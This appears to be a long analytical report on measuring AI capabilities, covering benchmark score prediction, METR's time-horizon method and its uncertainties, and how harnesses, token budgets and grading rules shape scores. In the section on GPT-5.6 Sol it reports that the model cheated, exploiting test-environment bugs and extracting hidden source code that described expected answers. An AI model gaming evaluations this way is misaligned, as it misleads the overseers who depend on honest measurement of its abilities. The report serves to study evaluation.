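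They compared this with ordinary matrix completion on two collections, keeping each model's results on about half of the tasks. On 16 tasks from Every Eval Ever, a community store of test results, the mean error fell from 9.6 percentage points to 7.0. On 18 tasks from HELM, an academic benchmark suite, using the answers reduced the error only from 10.5 to 10.4 when all 93 models were available, but from 13.9 to 12.0 when only ten were. Stored answers would therefore be most valuable for a new benchmark that few models have taken. They are hard to get, because most large leaderboards publish only scores.

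### Running part of a benchmark

An evaluator who can use the new model can instead run it on a random sample of a benchmark's questions. If the model's true score is 70%, a sample of 100 questions gives a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or 4.6 points. The median error is about two-thirds of that, 3.1 points. By the same arithmetic, roughly 45 questions would match BenchPress's median error of 4.6 points. Running that many takes little compute on a multiple-choice test, but may take a lot on a benchmark whose tasks each take hours. Random sampling works equally well whether or not the model resembles earlier ones.

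Researchers have tried to do better by choosing the questions. Much of this work builds on tinyBenchmarks, by Polo and colleagues (2024), which applies item response theory, the approach behind the ECI, to single questions. Older models' right and wrong answers show how hard each question is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. The method then picks a small, informative set of questions and infers the new model's full score from its answers to them. Fluid Benchmarking, by Hofmann and colleagues (2025), makes the test adaptive, so a model that answers well gets harder questions next.

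Both methods need detailed records of many older models, which a new benchmark doesn't have. In *Coresets Before Score Sets*, Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) choose the questions from their text alone, looking for a subset that contains a close match for every question in the full collection. They tested this on about 61,500 questions from 35 benchmarks, with 18 frontier models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With 70 to 200 questions, the method preserved the models' overall scores better than twelve alternatives. Item response theory did poorly here because 18 models were too few to estimate the questions' properties reliably. The paper's headline error of 0.008 is normalized, so it does not mean the scores were within 0.8%.

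Seventy questions across 35 benchmarks is two per benchmark, which is too few to estimate a model's score on any one of them. At best, the method can estimate averages accurately, and an average can look accurate because an overestimate in coding cancels an underestimate in mathematics. Yao and colleagues therefore also report the error within each of five areas, which is more useful than the overall error to someone choosing a model for one kind of work.

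### When the new model is better than all earlier ones

Nearly all of these methods learn from older models, so the important test is whether they work on newer and stronger ones. Zeng and Papailiopoulos took 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and predicted each model's scores using only models released before it. With one known score per model, the median error was 9.2 points. It fell to 4.8 with five known scores and 2.6 with ten.

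These medians are too low because here too the known scores counted as predictions with no error. The typical model in the test had 34 scores. If ten are known, the reported median is about the seventh-smallest of the 24 real prediction errors, when it should be about the twelfth. The effect is extreme for Grok 3 Beta, which had only 21 scores. Its reported error with ten known scores was 0.5 points, which is almost meaningless. The distortion is smallest for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had 79 scores. Its errors were 9.1, 7.0 and 5.7 points with one, five and ten known scores, so extra scores do improve the predictions, but much more slowly than the reported medians imply.

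A newer model is not always a stronger one, either. The 27 include small models such as GPT-4.1 nano, which was weaker than many earlier models. GPT-5 is more relevant because it is about 3 points above the earlier o3 on the ECI. The median prediction error for GPT-5 was 14.0 points with one known score, among the worst in the test, but 4.7 with five, close to the typical result. It therefore seems possible to predict the results of a model slightly stronger than its predecessors reasonably well if several of its own scores are known.

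The age of the data matters too. Predictions for the newest third of the models were clearly better when based on the middle third than on the oldest third, with three scores revealed each time. Removing the models most similar to the one being predicted also made the predictions worse. Zhang and colleagues (2025), whom the paper cites, found that predictions are reliable only for models that perform similarly to those used in the fit.

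A large step in capability would be harder to predict because curves that fit the older scores about equally well can give very different predictions for the new model. Suppose two older models, at 130 and 135 on the ECI, scored 2% and 5% on a very hard benchmark. A curve with a difficulty of 165 and a slope of 0.1 predicts 2.9% and 4.7%, while one with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2 predicts 1.8% and 4.7%. Both fit within a percentage point, but for a new model at 155, the first predicts 27% and the second 73%. No program could tell from the older scores alone which curve is right.

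Zeng and Papailiopoulos accept that predicting a stronger model from weaker ones alone is outside BenchPress's scope. For that they recommend observational scaling laws, a method by Ruan and colleagues (2024) that summarizes models with a few capability measures and fits a separate curve for each target task. But this method needs a nearly complete table of scores. On their sparse table, the better of two versions had a median error of 5.9 points, compared with 4.6 for BenchPress.

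*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) contains the most direct test of methods that use a subset of questions. It ranks models by their true score, fits each method to the bottom 50% or 70%, and predicts the scores of the top 30% from a tenth of the questions. All but one of the methods did worse than averaging the new model's results on a random sample of questions. gp-IRT, the estimator from tinyBenchmarks, also did worse than this average, although it deteriorated less than most methods.

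The exception was augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW). It predicts the answers to all the questions from the old pattern, then measures its error on a random sample and corrects the total, which compensates if the old pattern no longer holds. Even so, AIPW's advantage over the plain random sample was within the statistical uncertainty. A random sample is therefore the safer choice for a model that may be far ahead of its predecessors, and AIPW is worth adding where the older data exist.

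| Study | Models held out for testing | Newer than those used for fitting? | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos, main test | Half the scores of every model | No | Median 4.6 points |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos, release-date test | 27 models from 2025 | Yes | Median 4.8 points with five known scores, which count as exact |
| Saha and colleagues | A tenth of the models at a time | No split by date | 0.91 standard deviations on the BenchPress table |
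| Helm and colleagues | Gaps made by removing known results | No split by date | Mean 7.0 points (Every Eval Ever) and 10.4 points (HELM) |
| Yao and colleagues | A third of 18 models at a time | No split by date | Lowest of 13 methods |
| *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* | The strongest 30% | Stronger, but not necessarily newer | All methods but AIPW worse than a random sample |

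Only one of these studies tests on models newer than those used for fitting, and only one tests on models that are all stronger. Testing whether a method works for a new leading model requires both, and no study here does both.

### Gaps that are not random

The standard theory of matrix completion also assumes that the gaps are random, but in public tables the scores are concentrated among popular models and popular benchmarks. Newer models also tend to be reported on different benchmarks from older ones, which leaves fewer benchmarks in common. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table, GDPval, a test of professional tasks, has a correlation of 0.99 with WideSearch, a test of web research. That correlation is a less reliable basis for prediction than it looks, because it comes from only five models, all of them frontier models. In such a small group, the strongest model overall tends to win on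 both tests, so almost any two benchmarks would appear to measure the same thing.

Developers' choices about what to publish are a more serious problem. Suppose a company runs ten benchmarks, and its model's results scatter around their expected values with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the company publishes only the five that came out best relative to expectations, those scores will be about 2 points too high on average. Matrix completion treats the higher average as evidence of a stronger model and raises its predictions for the empty cells, including the five the company left out.

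Researchers can't detect this bias by hiding known scores and predicting them, because somebody chose to publish every one of those scores. BenchPress's typical error of 4.6 points therefore applies only to published results. Its error on the results that developers withheld could be larger, and nobody can calculate it from the public table.

The paper's table of scores probably adds to the problem, because when sources disagreed about a score, the developer's release post took priority and independent leaderboards came last. The paper is also inconsistent about how many scores come from the model's own developer. According to the text, roughly half come from elsewhere, but according to a chart caption, about four in five come from the developer's own materials. BenchPress is best understood as predicting what a developer would report, which may be higher than what an independent tester would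 find.

Saha and colleagues' tests of MatrixFormer give some idea of how much the pattern of gaps can matter. On twelve ordinary data tables, covering subjects such as house prices and wine quality, its error was 0.69 standard deviations when they removed values at random and 1.54 when the chance of removal depended on the value itself. Part of the increase may come from the way they scale the errors, and the results may not carry over to AI evaluations. But MatrixFormer did much worse when gaps depended on the missing values even though its training included tables with such gaps.

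The best remedy is for an outsider to choose some of the missing tests at random and run them. If the model scores 3 points below the predictions on average, the other predictions are probably too high by a similar amount. A handful of runs could reveal a large bias. Subtracting the average error from the remaining predictions is the same correction that AIPW makes within a benchmark.

### From the ECI to a time horizon

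METR's time horizon is often the most awaited result, and it can take more than two months to arrive. Until then, forecasters can estimate it from the ECI, using the relationship Ho and colleagues found between capability and the logarithm of the horizon. Unlike an extrapolation by date, this estimate uses the new model's own scores.

Suppose a new model's ECI is 10 points above that of a model with a two-hour horizon. At the launch-time rate of about 5 points per doubling, 10 points is two doublings, so the new model's estimated horizon is 8 hours. If the ECI could be wrong by 3 points either way, the estimate ranges from about 5 to 12 hours.

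That range leaves out the scatter around the relationship, which is larger. Capability explained 85% of the variation in Ho and colleagues' data, so the typical miss was √0.15, or 39%, of the standard deviation of the horizons. If that standard deviation were three doublings, for example, the typical miss would be about 1.2 doublings. With the uncertainty in the ECI added, a 90% range would run from a quarter of the estimate to four times it, or from 2 to 32 hours. Some of the scatter comes from errors in METR's measurements, so the true relationship may be tighter. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is nearly as wide in proportion to its estimate.

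The rate may also have changed. If a doubling now takes 4 ECI points, the estimate in this example rises to about 11 hours, and if it takes 6 points, the estimate falls to about 6 hours. An estimate like this can place a model with the 8-hour models rather than the 1-hour ones, but it can't rank two models that came out in the same month.

Artificial Analysis has at times added new models to its Intelligence Index before testing them, labeling the value as an estimate until it completes an independent evaluation. This is better than leaving a blank that readers will fill with the developer's claims, as long as the label stays attached and the measured value later replaces the estimate. Publishers of rankings should also keep the old estimates on record, since comparing them with the measured values would show how large the errors usually are.

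However, labels get lost when other people copy the numbers. The Intelligence Index is one of the 133 columns in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table. If a provisional value entered that column as an ordinary score, BenchPress would treat an estimate as a measurement and use it to predict the new model's other results.

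## Measuring a model that solves the hardest tasks in the test

A nearly perfect benchmark score gives only a lower bound on a model's capability, and METR's time horizon has a similar weakness. METR finds the horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. This estimate is reliable only if the model fails many tasks, and the newest models solve many of METR's longest tasks.

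### From passes and failures to a time horizon

Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and others at METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025. A year later, METR's task set had about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. The shortest tasks take a person about a second, and the longest take between 20 and 30 hours.

Each attempt by a model counts as a pass or a failure. METR then fits this curve to the results:

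success probability = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The logarithms are natural, and σ is the same logistic function as in the ECI. Unlike the ECI, the curve uses human completion times as its measure of difficulty, so METR can fit each model separately.

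Rearranging the curve gives the task length at which the model should succeed with any chosen probability p:

horizon at p = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For a success rate of 80%, this becomes h(1/4)^(1/β). With a slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon is about a tenth of the 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 had roughly this slope. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its original 50% horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon as 27 minutes.

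METR picks the values of h and β that make the observed results most likely. It weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones. It calculates the confidence interval with the bootstrap, which draws task families at random, with repeats allowed, then draws tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks, and fits the curve again. After many rounds, the spread of the results gives the interval. If the estimate depends heavily on a few tasks, it will change a lot depending on whether they are in the sample, and the interval will be wide.

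### Why the estimate becomes unstable

With a slope of 0.6, a small change in the success rate near the middle of the curve changes the horizon a lot. A model that succeeds on 45% of 12-hour tasks has a horizon of 8.6 hours, and one that succeeds on 55% has a horizon of 16.8 hours, about 1.95 times as long.

METR has too few long tasks to measure success rates that precisely. Only 31 of its tasks take people 8 hours or more. If all 31 took 12 hours and a model solved half of them, the standard error of its success rate would be 9 percentage points, and a 95% range for its horizon would run from about 3.5 to 41 hours.

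Results on shorter tasks narrow this range, because the same curve has to fit them too. But they are not much help in deciding where the curve crosses 50%, as a comparison of two possible curves shows:

| Task length | Expected success, h = 12 hours and β = 0.6 | Expected success, h = 24 hours and β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% | 91% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 83% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 71% |
| 8 hours | 56% | 63% |
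| 16 hours | 46% | 55% |

One horizon is double the other, yet the curves are almost identical up to an hour and differ by only 9 points at 16 hours.

Claude Opus 4.6 came close to the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Its time horizon was estimated at 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is so high because failures on medium-length tasks are only weak evidence against a very long horizon, and METR had no tasks of several days that could rule one out. David Rein of METR, whom Lee quotes, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

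Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, compared the result with her forecast from January. Her median guess for the longest horizon at the end of 2026 had been 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. She works at METR and did not take the 12-hour figure literally, but after Opus 4.6 she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. The interval alone could not have established this, because it runs from about the horizon of Opus 4.5, the previous Claude Opus model, to well beyond her 80th percentile for December.

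But as with the ECI, comparing separate intervals overstates the uncertainty about which of two models is better, because both models attempted the same tasks. A better comparison of Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 would resample the tasks repeatedly, score both models on each sample, and record how often Opus 4.6 scores higher.

### How much the analysis matters

In March 2026 METR published a researcher's review of how far its estimates depend on modeling choices. The review was prompted by a mistake METR had just corrected, a penalty on β² in its fit that made the curves slightly too flat. For a strong model, a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Suppose a model succeeds on 70% of 4-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is 13.4 hours if the slope is 0.7 and 16.4 hours if it is 0.6. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, and Opus 4.6's fell from about 14.5 hours to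 12.

The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. A failure where the curve predicted 99.9% success counts about ten times as heavily in the fit as a failure where it predicted 50%. The program reduces the penalty for such failures by flattening the whole curve, which raises the 50% horizon of a strong model.

The researcher showed this by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

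The researcher also tried eleven other ways of fitting the results. One capped the predicted success rate at 99.5% to allow for occasional mistakes. Others smoothed the data without assuming a shape for the curve. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

The researcher compared the methods by leaving out one task family at a time and predicting each model's results on it. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best. By the review's figures, that curve puts Opus 4.6 at about 8 hours 20 minutes. This is a good reason to doubt the extra hours in the published estimate, but the comparison could cover only the tasks METR has, so it can't establish which curve is right for tasks that take a week.

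**Public tasks.** The descriptions and solutions of 34 of the 228 tasks are public, so a model could have seen them in training. When the researcher excluded these tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from excluding RE-Bench, which consists of five machine-learning research tasks. On one of them, the success rate rose from 0% for Opus 4.5 to 100% for Opus 4.6. On three others, it rose from 25–50% to 86–100%.

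Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them. The RE-Bench tasks involve optimizing something, such as the speed of a program, and Opus 4.6 is generally good at that. The high scores therefore seem genuine, but a handful of tasks that suited the model's strengths added almost five hours to its horizon.

**Errors in task lengths.** When people have completed a task, METR uses the geometric mean of their times. Otherwise, a researcher estimates how long it would take. The review found that about 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of 3 of the true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of 4. A task that a researcher estimates at 8 hours could easily take 2 hours or 32. Under the review's error model, four successful attempts would shrink the factor of 3 to about 1.6.

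These errors don't simply cancel out, because the tasks with the longest listed times are disproportionately the ones whose times METR has overestimated, just as the top scorers on an exam include more than their share of lucky guessers. When a strong model solves these tasks, METR overestimates its abilities.

As a rough check, the researcher reduced every task length above 8 hours to exactly 8. Recent models' horizons fell by 10–15%, and some stayed above 8 hours, so gross overestimates of the longest tasks don't explain the high figures. But this check doesn't catch smaller errors, such as a 2-hour task listed at 6 hours.

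The researcher also added random errors to the task lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to lengths with no errors. This lowered Opus 4.6's estimated horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes. The extrapolation is fragile, because adding as much error as the data already contain sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. As a best guess, the researcher would cut leading models' horizons by about 30% to correct for errors in task lengths, but cannot rule out any cut from 0% to 60%.

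| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's method after the March correction | 11 h 59 min |
| Same slope for every model | About 8 h 20 min |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5 h 20 min |

The researcher concludes that reasonable choices generally keep the estimate inside the confidence interval. That is true of each change alone, but nearly all of them lower the estimate. The combined figure of 5 hours 20 minutes is barely above the interval's lower limit, and two other curve shapes put it slightly below that limit, at 5 hours 13 minutes and 5 hours 9 minutes. Someone who needs a single number for Opus 4.6 would do better to use 8 hours than 12.

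Even so, the review treats the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty. Switching between reasonable curve shapes changes the horizon of Opus 4.6 by a factor of about 1.5, while drawing a different sample of tasks often changes a horizon by a factor of 2 in either direction. About 230 tasks have to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours. They also differ in subject and messiness, so a model's horizon depends on which kinds happen to be common at each length, as in the RE-Bench result.

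The bootstrap allows for some of this by redrawing the tasks, but it can only draw from tasks METR already has. If the set contains no work of a certain kind, the interval doesn't reflect how the model would do at it. Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty for a model. The researcher mentions that a task's difficulty for AI could be estimated separately from the time it takes people, but did not test this.

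### What "at least 16 hours" means

METR reported a 50% horizon of "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview, a later and stronger Anthropic model. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its task set. Only some of the 31 long tasks take more than 16 hours, and none takes more than 30, so METR could not confidently distinguish a 20-hour horizon from a 60-hour one.

METR's figure means that the model should succeed at least half the time on tasks that would take skilled people about 16 hours. The newsletter post *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes the result as success on some tasks of that length. This is a much weaker claim, because even a model with a 4-hour horizon should complete about 30% of 16-hour tasks, assuming a slope of 0.6.

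A lower bound also depends on the listed task lengths. If the tasks METR lists at 16 hours take people 10, the bound should be 10 hours. Saying "at least" accounts for the lack of harder tasks, but not for errors in the times of the existing ones.

Plotting a lower bound of 16 hours as if it were a measured value can make progress appear to slow down when it hasn't. Suppose five models come out at equal intervals, with true horizons of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 hours, and the test can't measure anything above 16. The chart would show 4, 8, 16, 16 and 16. On a logarithmic scale, the best-fit straight line through those points rises half as fast as the line through the true horizons.

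Averages have the same problem. If two models have horizons of 6 and 10 hours and a third has at least 16, their average is at least 10.7 hours. Reporting the average as exactly 10.7 hours would treat the longest horizon the test can measure as the third model's actual horizon.

When some patients are still alive at the end of a study, medical researchers record that each survived for at least a certain time, without assuming a date of death. A trend line for time horizons can likewise treat Mythos Preview's horizon as at least 16 hours. Lines that predict 20 or 60 hours both fit that bound, while a line that predicts 5 hours fits it badly. On a chart, an arrow pointing up from 16 hours would show this better than a dot.

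### Adding harder tasks

The obvious remedy is to add harder tasks. The tasks used to estimate the original time horizons mostly took people 8 hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In January 2026, METR released a larger set, Time Horizon 1.1. It revised 53 tasks, added 73 and removed 15, which brought the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people at least 8 hours rose from 14 to 31.

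METR then calculated horizons for some of the same models again. The models had not changed, so the differences show how much an estimate can depend on the test. These figures predate the March correction:

| Model | Old horizon in minutes (95% interval) | New horizon in minutes (95% interval) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
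| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

The November version of GPT-4 was well ahead of the March version on the old task set but is level with it on the new one. GPT-5's horizon went from less than half that of Opus 4.5 to two-thirds of it. Estimates generally fell for older models and rose for newer ones, which also made the trend steeper.

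METR had moved to different testing software at the same time, but that explains little of the change. When it ran three models on the new tasks with both the old and new software, each model's two horizons were nearly the same (116 and 119 minutes for o3). METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

Most of the new estimates lie inside the old intervals, which METR mentions as a sign of agreement. It also points out that this evidence is weaker than it seems, because the intervals describe how far an estimate might move with an entirely new set of tasks, and 155 of the 228 tasks came from the old set. A 55% rise for GPT-5 is rather large given that overlap.

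The added long tasks lowered the upper limit for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times its estimate to 2.3 times. The ratio for GPT-5 hardly changed, because the old set already contained enough tasks that it failed. The improvement didn't last. Opus 4.6, released in February, had an upper limit 5.5 times its estimate, a wider margin than Opus 4.5 had on the old set.

Evaluators need tasks much longer than the horizon they want to measure. With a slope of 0.6, a model with a 16-hour horizon should succeed 20% of the time on tasks that take people about 160 hours, or a month of full-time work. A test set whose longest tasks take 30 hours covers only a small part of the range over which such a model's success rate falls.

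Evaluators also need many such tasks. To estimate a horizon to within a factor of 2 with 95% confidence, they would need roughly 90 independent tasks near that length if they used only those. At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, one human attempt at each task would cost $72,000 in total if the tasks took 16 hours each, and $720,000 if they took 160. Some people would fail, and their attempts would give no usable completion time.

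METR has so far avoided much of that expense by estimating how long tasks take people. Of the 31 long tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, only 5 have times from people who completed them. Adding more tasks with estimated times would narrow the confidence interval by more than it reduced the true uncertainty, because the bootstrap treats every listed time as exact.

### The November 2026 update

METR published its next large revision on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on tasks relevant to how much AI could speed up its own development. The title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review, says that METR added more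 open-ended work and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. METR found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that models are weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

The longer tasks address the lack of an upper limit, but they make the result depend more on estimates of how long tasks take people. Independent errors in those estimates partly cancel out, but if researchers overestimate every month-long task by half, a horizon that depends on those tasks will also be too long by half. The bootstrap can't reveal this shared error, because every sample it draws contains it. Timing people on even a few of the longest tasks would show whether the estimates are consistently too high or too low.

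Kinniment and colleagues use an index called MCI alongside the time horizon and include robustness checks and diagnostics of the horizon fit. A second index is a useful check if it rests on different assumptions about difficulty, but it can't make up for a shortage of hard tasks.

The judgment tasks produced the clearest failures. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR researchers scored them. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

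A score of zero has the opposite problem to a perfect score, because it sets an upper limit on the models' ability but no lower one. It doesn't show whether the models came close. If there were few attempts, the upper limit may also be well above zero. For example, if staff had judged 30 designs and rejected them all, the true share of useful designs could still be as high as about 10%. The meaning of a zero also depends on how many human designs the same staff would have accepted. The philosophy task is easier to interpret because it has a human score for comparison.

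Judgment tasks are also hard to combine with other tasks in a single time horizon. Suppose a model has a 16-hour horizon on coding tasks and a 15-minute horizon on judgment tasks, with the same slope for both. In a test with equal numbers of both kinds at every length, it would succeed half the time on 2-hour tasks. Its overall horizon would be 2 hours, which is far too low for its coding and far too high for its judgment. With a larger share of coding tasks, the same model would get a longer horizon. Reporting a separate horizon for each kind of task is more informative.

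The usual explanation for the gap is how models are trained. Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts, works best when a program can check the answer, as it often can in coding and mathematics. It is harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes months to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests but said a fuller understanding would take much more research. He was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

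In a related criticism, Naam argues that the older tests tend to favor clear-cut tasks over messy ones, even within computer science, because evaluators need a mechanical way to mark success. He credits METR with trying to fix this.

OpenAI's internal data suggest that the difference could be large. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If we treat those ranges as single task lengths of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, METR's formula gives a slope of 0.66 and a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours.

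This figure is rough, because a curve with two unknowns can always pass exactly through two points. OpenAI's agents also differ from Mythos Preview, and OpenAI judges success differently from METR. But 2.2 hours is so far below 16 that these differences may not explain the whole gap. The type of work matters greatly even within OpenAI, where agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models.

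## When the score depends on how the model was run and graded

A model's score on the same tasks can change several-fold depending on the harness, the computing budget or the grading rules. These choices matter most for a new model's first scores, because evaluators usually developed the test with earlier models and its tools and limits suit what those models could do. Evaluators have also had only days or weeks for elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance.

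A sensible spending limit for an evaluation can become too low as models improve. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, extra budget used to make little difference because models lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes. A tight limit saved money and rarely changed the result. But AISI and Irregular found that frontier models released since November 2025 can make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. The old limits stop these models while they are still making progress.

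### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

METR (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol on its time-horizon tasks in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same type of harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

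METR calculated the 50% time horizon under three rules:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

If cheating counts as failure, the score measures what the model can get done by permitted means, which is what an employer who wants the work done properly needs to know. This score probably underestimates the model's ability, because it might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on without cheating. If cheating counts as success, the score measures how well the model can pass by any means. That matters to someone who relies on automatic checks, but it reveals little about how well the model writes software.

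Leaving out the runs where Sol cheated is meant to estimate how well it would do if it followed the rules. This works only if Sol would have done about as well on those runs without cheating as it did on the rest. If it cheated mostly when it was stuck, the score from the remaining runs is too high.

A small example shows why the figures differ so much. Suppose a model makes six attempts at each of two 16-hour tasks. Of the 12 attempts, three are honest successes, three are honest failures and six involve cheating. The model's success rate is 25% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the cheating runs are excluded and 75% if cheating counts as success. If these were the only data, METR's curve with a slope of 0.6 would give horizons of 2.6, 16 and 100 hours.

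Sol's result depended so heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating that METR considered none of the three figures robust. Two of them are also far above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR distrusts its task set. Without the runs that involved cheating, METR had no data for several informative long tasks, and the upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

The 11.3-hour figure has a narrower interval, but that interval doesn't include uncertainty about the choice of marking rule. Any cheating that METR missed counted as success, so the figure isn't a guaranteed lower bound. METR adds that the prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator could get a different horizon from the same model and marking rule.

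Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts the 11.3 hours roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. This is a fair comparison of what the two models achieve within the rules, but it doesn't show that they are equally capable, because the usual rule lowers a model's score more the more it cheats. METR relied instead on other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, and on the long-term trend, and concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

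### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, mainly because the second let it retain more information. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, Astra chose which notes to carry forward as it played. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and used compaction, which summarizes a conversation when it gets too long.

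OpenAI had complained about the official harness five weeks before Astra's launch. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol so had to work out each game again at every move. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

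OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra also show a large difference between harnesses. At the maximum reasoning effort, Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter. At lower settings, its Standard score fell as low as 17.5%, while its Provider Adapter score stayed at or above 96.7%. The best Provider Adapter run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 in the Standard harness.

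Astra's 62.7% is comparable with other models' scores in the Standard harness, and is eight times Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%. That comparison gives a ratio of nearly thirteen and attributes the new harness's effect to the new model.

Astra's 99.9% can be compared with other models' scores on the same games when those models use their own providers' context features. The closest figure for the older model, Sol, is 38.3%, but that score comes from the public games and Astra's from a semi-private set. In the official harness, Sol scored higher on the public games than on the semi-private ones, so the two sets may not be equally hard.

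ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a like-for-like comparison and thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with it. OpenAI prefers settings that match how its models are trained and sold. OpenAI has the better argument for someone who wants to know what Astra can do in a product. The Standard harness is more useful for ranking developers' models, and a better model can still score higher on it. But it may handicap a model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning more than one trained to keep written notes.

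The comparison with people also depends on the harness. In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions on 96% of levels than the human baseline, which is the median for people who completed the level. This is arguably a fairer comparison than one in the Standard harness, since people remember their own thoughts between moves. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness with tools for writing and running code, which the human players didn't have. It cautions that those results describe the model and its tools together.

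### How success rises with the budget

Models process text in small chunks called tokens, and evaluators usually cap how many a model may use in one attempt. For the tests it ran alongside Irregular, AISI raised its cap to 50 million tokens. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks with a cap of 50 million tokens but not with a cap of 10 million. The success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the cap doubled.

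AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The token budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. At that rate, reaching 35% would take about 95 million tokens, so the last 5 points would need 45 million more tokens, almost as many as the previous 25 points did.

A capped run gives a lower bound because a model that ran out of tokens might have solved the task with a larger budget, and its earlier successes would still count. AISI caps runs on its cyber ranges, which simulate attacks on whole networks, at 100 million tokens. It found that Claude Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit.

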